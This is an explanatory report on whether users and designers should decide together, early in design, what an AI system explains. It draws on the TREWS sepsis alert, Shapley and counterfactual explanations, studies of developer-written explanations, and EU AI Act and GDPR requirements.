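# Involving users and designers in early decisions about AI explanations

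## What an AI explanation is and how it becomes a design requirement

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of methods and designs that help people understand what an AI system does and why. The aim predates the term. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that MYCIN, a medical AI program of the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component. Today's methods can produce several different explanations of the same output, so someone has to choose among them. This report considers the proposal that the people who build an AI system and the people who will use it or be affected by its output should decide together, at the start of design, what the system explains, to whom and in what form. *Designer-User Communication for XAI* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) argues for such an early discussion.

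A hospital alert shows why the choice is not obvious. In 2017 a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States began using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It applies machine learning to patients' records to estimate who is at risk of sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that damages organs and often kills. After an alert, a physician opens a page to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in. The page lists the measurements the model used and their values, with a star beside the most important ones.

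The stars go some way towards answering one question: why this patient? A physician might have others. What would have to be different for the alert not to appear? How does the model combine measurements in general? Which patients did the developers test it on? How often is it wrong? (Often: over two years at five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.)

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who worked with TREWS. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly assumed TREWS checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They did not think knowing the logic behind a single case would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at feature importance. One emergency physician wanted to know whether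 the patients in the validation study resembled those on the ward. Another wanted to know the motivation behind the tool, because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool."

That example comes from one hospital where staff had taken to the system, and wishes differ elsewhere. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), clinicians did want to know which predictors a model included and which it left out. A 2026 review, *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, emphasizes thresholds, false alarms and calibration, which means that among patients given a 20% risk, about one in five should have the predicted outcome.

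### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single output, such as an alert for one patient. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, such as which measurements usually raise the score or where its predictions tend to fail.

Some models are understandable by design. A person can follow a small decision tree from the top branch to the answer, or read the weights of a linear model. Neural networks and other "black boxes" are not understandable in this way, but they often predict more accurately. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between the two kinds of model as a trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

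The usual remedy for a black box is a post-hoc explanation, which a second algorithm computes after training without altering the model. Most explanation techniques for large language models are of this type, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026). One common version highlights the words in a prompt that influenced the answer. Because a separate algorithm produces the explanation, it can misdescribe the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a loan refusal explained by reference to the applicant's "employment stability" when the model never used that information. Such an explanation may sound sensible to the applicant, but it lacks faithfulness, meaning it does not reflect what actually produced the output.

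Two forms of local explanation are common. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is the "closest" alternative input that yields a different outcome.

The two can be very different. Suppose a model computes a risk score from only two factors, A and B, and a score of 0.30 or more triggers an alert.

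| Factors present | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A alone | 0.30 |
| B alone | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.50 |

A patient with both factors scores 0.50, which is 0.40 more than a patient with neither. How much of that 0.40 belongs to A? It depends on the order of counting. If A comes first, it lifts the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a rise of 0.20. If B is already there, A lifts the score from 0.20 to 0.50, a rise of 0.30. Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a payout among players, deal with this by averaging over every possible order:

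- Share of A: (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25
- Share of B: (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

The shares add up to exactly 0.40, which is a large part of their appeal. With many factors there are too many combinations to compute, so in practice software estimates the average from a sample.

The counterfactual explanation is shorter. Without A, the score would be 0.20 and there would be no alert. Without B, the score would be 0.30 and there would still be an alert. Removing A lowers the score by 0.30, although A's Shapley share is 0.25. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against confusing a share with the effect of removing an input. A share is an average over combinations of inputs, so it doesn't show what would happen if one input changed.

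The TREWS stars came from yet another calculation. The developers replaced one measurement at a time with the population average and ranked the measurements by how much the predicted risk changed. In the invented example, a similar one-at-a-time removal gives 0.30 to A and 0.20 to B. These add up to 0.50, which is more than the total to be divided between them. The excess would matter in a display with percentages, but it hardly matters for a ranking, and TREWS showed clinicians no numbers.

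Shares also depend on the point of comparison. The invented example starts from a patient with neither factor, while *Shapley Values* starts from the average prediction over a reference dataset. In one of its cases, a model gives a particular penguin a low probability of being female, and two different explanations are correct. Bill length has the largest effect when the penguin is compared with all penguins, but body weight is the main reason for the low probability when it is compared with penguins of the same species.

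Neither form of explanation shows what causes sepsis. Most attribution methods compute associations, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even more rarely. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. If factor A were a laboratory value, a drug that lowered it would lower the score but might do nothing for the patient.

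### From a need to a feature

An explanation need is something a person wants clarified about a system, stated from that person's point of view. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) stresses that these needs are subjective and vary with a user's experience of the system and with the situation. The emergency physician's wish to know about the validation population is a need, but it isn't yet something anyone can build.

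An explanation requirement restates the need as what the system must explain, to whom, when and in what form. For the physician, an invented example might read, "When a physician opens an alert, the page shows the number, age range and hospital type of the patients in the validation study, in at most two lines." A developer can build the feature, which is the two lines on the screen, and a tester can check it against the requirement.

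Software engineers have been looking for a standard form for such statements since at least 2019. Köhl and colleagues proposed a sentence, reproduced in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), with blanks for the system, the target group, the context, the thing that needs explaining and the aspect of it that matters. Critics objected that the sentence still leaves open exactly what the system has to explain. The objection seems fair, because "TREWS must be explainable for physicians during a shift with respect to the reasons for an alert" fills in every blank, yet either the stars or a counterfactual would satisfy it.

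Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, also want requirements to specify the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for accepting it. They warn that a loose requirement is hard to validate and an overly tight one may be impossible to build. Preliminary findings from the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), suggest that when practitioners were unclear at the outset about what they meant by an explanation, they wrote underspecified requirements. They then had no good way to tell whether the finished explanation was adequate.

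Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three responses to a need for explanation: a direct reply to the user, for example from a support desk; an explanation inside the application; and a change to the system that removes or reduces the need. The developers of TREWS did something close to the third. Physicians distrusted warnings that they could not check at the bedside, so after feedback from clinicians the developers held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Physicians can verify such an alert by examining the patient, which leaves less to explain, but they receive the warning later.

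All this happens inside a project with a fairly standard course. The technical specification ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), from two international standards bodies, follows explainability through these stages:

- **Inception:** the organisation decides what the system is for and whether to build it.
- **Design and development:** the team gathers data, chooses and trains a model, and builds the interface.
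- **Verification and validation:** the team checks the system against its requirements and its intended use.
- **Deployment:** the system enters real work.
- **Operation and monitoring:** staff use the system while someone watches its performance, with further validation and re-evaluation along the way.
- **Retirement:** the organisation takes the system out of service.

Real projects return to earlier stages. From November 2017 to March 2018, the TREWS team ran its alert only in the emergency department and was still refining the model and the workflow while physicians used it. In the proposal, "early" means inception and the first part of design, before anyone has settled on a model. Elicitation, which means finding out what stakeholders need from a system, would begin then. Stakeholders are the people who build, use or oversee the system, or who feel its effects. The timing matters more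 for some explanations than for others. A team can add a post-hoc method to an existing model, but it cannot turn a trained neural network into a decision tree without building a new model.

### Participatory design and its arrival in XAI

The idea that users should take part in such decisions comes from the workplace. In the late 1970s, researchers and Scandinavian trade unions began joint projects because they were concerned that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to these projects, and *Pragmatic Tools or Empowering Friends?* (2025) dates it to the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s and 1980s. One of its central principles was mutual learning, in which designers study how people do their work and workers learn what the technology could do. In participatory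 design, or co-design, users therefore help make the decisions rather than only answering a questionnaire or testing a finished product.

By 2020 researchers were applying the idea to explanations. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020), on AI moderation of players' behaviour, proposed that the platform invite both punished and "innocent" players to work out what a good explanation would be. In *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization* (2021), Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues built a co-design workshop around explanation methods for a data visualisation system, and treated the participants as experts in their own working lives. *The AI-DEC* (2024) supplied a deck of cards for co-designing explanations, and noted that there were still few ways to involve end-users, the people who work with a system's output,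 in designing them.

The wider field of AI has adopted the vocabulary of participation more readily than the practice. Elmqvist and colleagues cite an analysis by Corbett and colleagues, who placed most recent participatory AI research on the lower rungs of a ladder from informing people to handing them control. They also cite Delgado and colleagues, who found that most participatory efforts came late in development, after the core decisions about a system's architecture.

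Guidance for designers has a similar gap. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, searched for papers published before November 2023, screened 414 and kept 35. They drew 330 design principles from these papers, after splitting up those that contained several ideas. The field had no settled definition of human-centred XAI, so they defined it as "a design process to support users' understanding of an AI system," supported by XAI techniques and the participation of key stakeholders. Because this definition makes human-centred XAI a process, a team cannot achieve it by installing a better attribution method.

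Only 11 of the 330 principles concern the involvement of users and stakeholders, although the definition includes this involvement as a main support. The largest group, with 137 principles, concerns the explanations and the algorithms behind them. These counts show what researchers chose to write down, not what works. Sorting the principles also required judgement, and agreement between the two coders was substantial but far from perfect. One of the 11 principles is that designers should measure whether a solution that meets one stakeholder's explanation needs will harm the interests of the others.

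## The case for discussing explanations before the model is built

The proposal to bring users and designers together at the start rests on three arguments. First, developers who work alone tend to write explanations that only other developers can follow. Second, some early technical choices rule out explanations that people later need. Third, European law treats explanation as something the makers of a system have to design into it. Evidence exists for all three, but it often supports a narrower conclusion than the proposal.

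### Developers writing for developers

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), Nahar, Omar and colleagues gave 194 graduate students about eight hours each to explain a medical device to the people who would use it. The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, and few were novices. About 63% had worked, interned or done research as data scientists, and 51% had worked or interned as software engineers.

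The device was hypothetical, though similar ones are on sale. It would screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would take it to mobile clinics and patients' homes, and a neural network would grade each image of an eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). The students received the trained network and a set of images. They had to write a global explanation, such as a handbook entry, and an explanation of a single result, such as a printed handout. They had already had lectures and a lab session on explanation techniques, with a brief warning that different readers need different things.

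The first experiment, with 124 students, tested whether a written policy would help. The researchers wrote six versions, combining a short or long text with one of two stated purposes (better collaboration between people and AI, or the dignity of individuals) or with none. The short text was a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for plain-language documentation, the name of the organisation responsible and clear explanations of outcomes. The long text added a list of requirements, including the system's limitations, the personal data it used, a way to report harm and, for untrained readers, an eighth-grade reading level. Students judged their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

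The policy's wording made almost no difference. Students reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible, although every version asked for this. In 98% of the explanations of single results, students used tools from standard software libraries to highlight pixels or draw boxes on the image of the eye, often without explaining how to read the picture.

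In a stricter second experiment, 70 students in another semester all received the long policy, wrote both the handbook for nurses and the handout for patients, and lost marks if they did not comply. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% disclosed which personal data the system used, and 47% gave a proper way to report misuse or harm.

The quality of the explanations hardly changed. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that about 88% would make sense only to someone with machine-learning expertise. Students wrote about "kappa" and "confusion matrix" where a nurse would expect sensitivity and specificity. Among explanations for patients, the share requiring such expertise was 87.7% in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. The only statistically significant improvement was that more explanations, mainly the handbooks, covered both the model and how people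 would use the device. The grading may not account for all of that improvement, because the second group was also assigned its readers.

Only four explanations of single results passed the reading test. The test is a formula based on the length of sentences and words, so "retinopathy" counts against a handout even if the handout explains it well. One of the better attempts began, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." It then said what this meant for the patient's sight and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. Even the good handouts contained more than clinicians had told the researchers they wanted. Some students explained how to read the highlighted image, when they could have left it out or shown reference photographs of each stage of the disease for patients to compare with their own.

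In their reflections, the students complained about having to write simple English, and one thought engineers should spend their time on "actual systems". Hardly any mentioned that they did not know what a nurse or a patient would want explained, which was arguably the bigger difficulty.

The researchers judged the students' explanations themselves. They had interviewed clinicians, patients and regulators, but no nurse or patient read the students' work. More importantly, neither experiment included a group that could talk to users, whereas a commercial team would usually have someone to ask. The results therefore show how badly developers can do without users, but the experiments didn't measure how much access to users would help. Nahar and colleagues think that contact with clinicians or patients could have helped, but they also recommend writing instruction, invented user profiles and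 better software tools.

The results also provide little evidence about timing, because most of the failures were in wording and emphasis. A nurse who read a draft a week before release could have objected to "kappa", and a student could have removed it in a minute.

Researchers who invent explanation methods seldom check them with people either. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts in the research database Scopus and found 18,254 English-language papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had not tested their explanations on anyone, and 128 (0.7% of the 18,254) had.

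The true share is probably higher. The search matched only certain phrases, so a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" but none of those phrases would have counted as untested. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five included tests with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the figure only to 7%.

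By any of these figures, a design team that takes a method from the research literature will usually find no evidence that people understand its explanations. The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants. Many used college students instead of the doctors or pilots the method was meant for, and many just asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable.

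Suh and colleagues caution that participation may not solve this, citing earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods they had helped create. A clinician who helped design an explanation may be a poor judge of whether other clinicians will understand it.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

The argument for discussing explanations early is that a team makes some decisions near the start that are hard to undo. The ones that matter most for explanations are the type of model, the data that go into it, the records it keeps and its connections to other software.

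If physicians need a rule they can follow from the measurements to the alert, a post-hoc method added to a neural network can only approximate one. Replacing the network at that point means training and validating a new model, setting its alert threshold again and getting staff used to different behaviour.

The students' eye-screening device shows how much a ready-made model can determine which explanations users get. Their network graded the eye directly from pixels, so highlighted pixels were the obvious explanation to extract. Eye specialists, however, describe retinopathy by its lesions, such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A model that first located lesions and then graded the eye could have listed the lesions in the handout, but someone would have had to mark them in thousands of training images to build it.

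The choice of input data limits explanations in a similar way, because a feature attribution can only be given for inputs the model receives. One student presented a chart that attributed part of the result to "image_embedding_973", one of the numbers that software had produced to summarise the picture. Rewording the label would not make it meaningful to a nurse, because no ordinary or medical term describes that number. A team that expects to explain individual inputs therefore has a reason to keep ones that people recognise, though this may make the model less accurate.

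Data that nobody collected are a worse problem. Nahar and colleagues wanted their students to be able to compare the network's accuracy across age groups and between men and women, so they added artificial ages and genders to the images. A real project would have to go back to the hospitals, where the information may be missing or the patients' consent may not cover the new use. The emergency physician who wanted to know whether the patients used to validate TREWS, the sepsis alert, resembled those on the ward can get an answer only if somebody recorded the validation patients' characteristics.

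To explain an alert from last March, a hospital needs a log of the measurements as they stood at that moment, the version of the model and the threshold then in use. Laboratories correct results and developers update models, so if the system stored only the fact of the alert, no explanation method can recover the rest. A developer can usually add logging later without much trouble, but it will cover only future cases. Logs of patients' data also need protection and a deletion date, which should be settled before the data are collected.

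A team that keeps good records can use them to build explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on loan decisions run by Huynh and colleagues, a team of researchers and regulators. The team first held two workshops and used them to draw up 13 categories of explanation. It then used the system's audit trail to build an explanation for loan applicants, in ordinary prose, that covered eight of these categories. The explanation included how the data had been collected, which no attribution method would reveal.

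Finally, an alert often appears inside software that the design team didn't build. A hospital's records system might accept only a score and one line of text. If an outside supplier controls that system, the team can request a change and wait, or put the explanation in a separate window that a busy physician may never open. Closed records software imposed this kind of limit at a hospital in Zurich. If a hospital is still negotiating with the supplier, it can write extra fields for the explanation into the contract.

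A team can change the wording, order and level of detail of an explanation at almost any point. It can also add attributions or counterfactuals later, as long as it can run the model on altered inputs. So rather than produce a finished explanation, the early discussion has to identify the questions whose answers depend on the model, the data, the logs or the supplier. Even that may be hard if users cannot say what they need from a system they have never seen.

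### Whether late changes really cost more

Software engineers have long made a broader claim, that any mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. The best-known form of this claim is a curve in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. On that curve, the cost of a fix in a large project rises about a hundredfold between the first requirements and delivery, and it rises less in small projects.

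*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found little evidence for the claim. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, which drew on 1970s projects at companies such as IBM, and the underlying data were not available to check. One later table listed nine sources as studies of the cost of errors, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

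They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used a method called the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time by the minute and record when each defect entered the product and when someone removed it. A defect meant any change needed to make a finished piece of work correct. For defects that entered with the requirements, the time per fix was as follows:

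| Stage at which the team fixed the defect | Median time (minutes) | Slowest tenth took at least (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Unit test (one component) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (components together) | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The late figures look higher, and the median at integration test is 2.54 times the first one. But fix times varied so widely that the differences between stages were not statistically significant. Only one comparison in the whole dataset was significant, a threefold increase for defects from the planning stage, and no result resembled Boehm's curve.

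How far these findings apply to other software is debatable. Half the projects lasted about two months or less, and the median team had six people. The teams fixed all these defects before delivery, whereas some of the most alarming figures in the older literature concern products already in use. Teams using this method also review their work at every stage, and they removed 44% of defects before coding began. Menzies and colleagues mention an earlier missile-defence project in which late fixes also stayed fairly cheap. Boehm credited that to a process that dealt with the risky architectural decisions first. If he was right, early care may partly explain a flat curve.

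The study is a good reason to stop using the hundredfold figure for explanations. Rewording a handout or moving a line on a screen is close to what these teams logged as a defect, and there is no sign that such a change takes dramatically more effort if it is delayed. Neither Boehm's figures nor the later ones measured the effort of replacing a model, collecting a missing variable from 20 hospitals or recovering data that was never logged, all of which take more than half an hour at any stage. A team can make the case for settling these early by working out what each one depends on in its own system, without a general law about how effort grows with delay.

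### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, justifies it partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system produced a given result. This difficulty makes it hard to judge whether someone was treated unfairly in, say, a job application or a claim for public benefits.

Three of the Act's articles directly concern explanations. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that put a high-risk system on the market, to design and develop it so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are organisations that use the system, such as hospitals or employment services. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of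 people and relevant information about the training and test data. The emergency physician asked for similar information about TREWS.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime.

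Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot.

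Articles 13 and 14 thus make explanation partly a matter of design, and a provider who first considers it after training the model is taking a legal risk. Neither article requires the provider to consult nurses, patients or jobseekers, so a company could in principle comply with both without meeting any users. Nahar and colleagues' students worked under a policy that demanded "clear, timely, and accessible" explanations, and most of them complied only superficially.

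The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed Articles 13 and 14. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. As of December 2026, the two articles do not yet apply. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

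It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, makes 2 August 2026 the general starting point and defers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it already applies. But the right to an explanation exists only where a system counts as high-risk, and the main rules for deciding that are in one of the deferred sections. A person who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today could expect a dispute over whether the right has any effect before December 2027.

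One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the omnibus mostly postponed them without fixing them. The postponement gives limited relief to a team that starts work now, because a recruitment system designed this winter may still be in use when the duties begin, and no official standard yet specifies how transparent it must be.

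Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

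It was long disputed whether all this amounts to a right to an explanation. State and colleagues recount that the words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, and that scholars disagreed about their force. Organisations could also point to Recital 63, which protects trade secrets, although official guidance said they could not use it to withhold all information.

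On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the person could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

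The ruling affects design. Information about how different data would have changed the result is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a team that has to provide it needs to be able to run the model on altered inputs. The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible but unfaithful post-hoc explanation would not be enough. They also mean that the company must have kept a record of the data and procedure it used at the time. However, the GDPR right covers only automated decisions, so it would normally not apply when a physician reads an alert and then decides about treatment.

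State and colleagues asked legal experts to assess typical XAI output. They designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft and limited it to the GDPR. They approached about 30 experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. In the questionnaire, each expert played the in-house legal adviser of an imaginary bank whose model had refused credit in two cases. One refusal was correct, because the customer was a high risk, and the other was a mistake.

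Every expert saw a global chart of Shapley-based shares, which showed the inputs that mattered most across all customers. Each expert also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a chart of that customer's shares, a table of counterfactual examples, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. A short text accompanied each.

The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, including one who had "read a paper or two." The global chart did worst because it didn't cover the customer's own case. One expert suspected it might mislead customers into thinking that moving money from savings to a current account would improve their chance of getting credit. A small majority thought the counterfactual examples would help a customer contest the decision, but not check whether it was lawful and fair. The experts' assessments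 did not differ noticeably depending on whether the bank had been right to refuse credit.

State and colleagues acknowledge that a study with nine selected experts and one invented bank cannot establish what the law requires. The experts also judged finished explanations that they had no part in making. Even so, some drew conclusions about how explanations should be developed. One spoke of the chance to "anticipate legal issues from the design stage", and others wanted developers to talk to consumers and not leave the design to engineers alone.

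The charts and tables showed how the model had arrived at the refusal. The most useful complaint came from two interviewees who also wanted a justification, meaning the reasons why the bank was entitled to refuse on those grounds. No explanation method in the study computes these reasons. Only the bank can supply them, and it would do well to check whether it has them before it chooses the model's inputs.

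## Who needs explanations and how their needs differ

An early discussion can reveal only the needs of the people who take part, so a design team has to work out whom to invite. For most systems, inviting only users and designers leaves out the managers who pay for the system, the officials who check it and, most importantly, affected people such as patients and jobseekers, who may never see its output.

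*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an invented hospital alert that estimates the risk that a patient with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. At least six groups could have questions about such an alert. The questions below are illustrations.

| Person | What the person has to do | A question the person might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and correct errors in the model | Why did patients who came back within a week get low scores? |
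| Physician or nurse (end-user) | Decide on care before the patient goes home | Does the score fit what I see in this patient, and is there anything I can treat? |
| Hospital manager | Decide whether the alert is worth its cost | How many extra appointments will it create, and how many of them will be unnecessary? |
| Patient (affected person) | Understand the decision or object to it | Did the score affect my care, and did it rest on anything about me that is wrong? |
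| Auditor or regulator | Check the system against the law and professional standards | Who tested it, on which patients, and does it work equally well for men and women? |
| Accident investigator | Reconstruct one case after harm | What was on the physician's screen that night, and which version of the model produced it? |

A feature attribution would partly answer the physician's question and might help the patient. The developer and the auditor need to know how the model behaves across many patients. The investigator needs a log, and the manager's question is hardly about the model's reasoning. The people in the table also want different formats. Martens and colleagues point out that regulators and auditors often want formal, rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity end-users want, and someone then has to choose between them.

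In practice, engineers have often been the main audience for explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with people at organisations that used explanation methods. Engineers and data scientists were the main readers of local explanations, which they used to check models before release. Some executives had promoted explainability as a company principle, but it sometimes became a formality.

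### Sorting people by role, aim and knowledge

Researchers have grouped the people who need explanations in several ways, and the choice of grouping affects who gets overlooked. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes four communities, one of which, "users", includes the people who operate a tool, the director of their company and the company's clients. For the heart-failure alert, that group would include the physician, the hospital manager and the patient. A team that interviewed only physicians could then believe it had covered the users and overlook the manager and the patient.

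Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish between users, affected parties, deployers, developers and regulators. They reviewed more than 100 publications, listed almost 30 things that people might want from explainable systems, and noted who was most likely to want each one. Developers want to find bugs, for example, and users want to know how far to trust the output. Affected parties want fairness and the chance to give informed consent. Deployers want the system to be accepted and legal, and regulators want to know who is accountable.

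The list is useful for prompting discussion in a meeting, but it is weak evidence of what anyone wants. Most of the publications claimed, without testing, that explanations serve these aims. Where a publication named no group, Langer and colleagues assigned one, mostly by common sense. For instance, they listed privacy as an aim of users, although the private data in a hospital alert are the patient's.

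Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise another scheme, the transparency standard P7001 from the engineering association IEEE. The standard's five groups are end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It has no group for developers or managers, but it includes people who become involved only after something has gone wrong, so they are easy to forget at the start.

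P7001 has a separate scale for each group. End users get nothing at level 0, general information about how the system works at level 1, and an interactive version of that information at level 2. At level 3 they can ask why the system did something in a specific case, and at level 4 they can ask "what if?" Level 5 is continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation. A hospital could require one of these levels in a purchase contract. However, the scale implies that each level is better than the one below, which is doubtful for "what if?" questions about a patient's treatment.

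Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to role lists in general, because a role mixes up what a person knows with what the person wants. Some lists include "consumers" of a model, which could mean doctors or patients, who would need different explanations. Roles also look fixed, but a person's needs change as they gain experience with the system.

Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks and courses), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social and physical setting. Someone who has lived with heart failure for ten years may know little cardiology but recognise the signs of a bad week before they show up in a blood test. Dhar and colleagues rate patients' subject knowledge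 as "low" in their table of stakeholders. Suresh and colleagues see this kind of experience as knowledge that designers lack, and as a reason to involve patients in design.

On the side of needs, they distinguish two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, from seven nearer objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- complying with rules
- acting on the output
- justifying an action to someone else
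- finding out how the system uses one's data
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

The level below these consists of tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. A physician might do that before acting on an alert, and a patient's lawyer might do it to contest the decision that followed. People who aren't developers can also help with debugging. A nurse who knows no machine learning might find a possible error by noticing that the alert always goes off after a particular drug.

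Suresh and colleagues tried their vocabulary on 58 papers and could describe the people and needs in all of them. That makes it flexible, but they did not test whether teams that use it design better explanations. It is also unwieldy, because three kinds of knowledge in three contexts, combined with seven objectives, give 63 possibilities, far more than a team could find participants for. A list of roles is probably better for deciding whom to invite, and the vocabulary for checking whether everyone invited knows and wants much the same things.

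Some evidence suggests that people's roles are a poor guide to the explanations they need. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. All but two had worked in more than one role, and a person's stakeholder group indicated only to a limited extent what they wanted explained. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Many of their needs were ones no explanation method would meet, such as access to an engineer or vendor they trusted. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some had to be able to explain the system to someone else.

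These were mid-career or senior people with postgraduate degrees, and 16 of the 18 were men. Such people move between roles more easily than a patient or a jobseeker does, so the finding may not hold for affected people.

### Differences within a role

Dhar and colleagues sort people into developers, operators, validators and subjects, and use their example of a heart-failure alert to show what can go wrong. The clinician who receives the alert is the obvious operator, so the team designs for the clinician and leaves out the patient, whom the decision affects most. The team also treats a senior cardiologist and an overworked trainee as a single user, although they may differ in how much time they have, how far they trust automation and how much they can take in during a shift.

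Clinicians think that experience affects how much someone needs explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They concluded that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, and that the need fades as people get used to a tool.

Both conclusions are plausible but rest on little evidence. Only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three had less than ten years' experience. The remark about junior staff that Rahman and colleagues quote comes from a senior nurse. Each participant gave one interview of about an hour and looked at a prototype, so nobody observed the need for explanations fading over time. A team that took these conclusions literally might ask its senior staff what trainees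 want instead of asking the trainees themselves.

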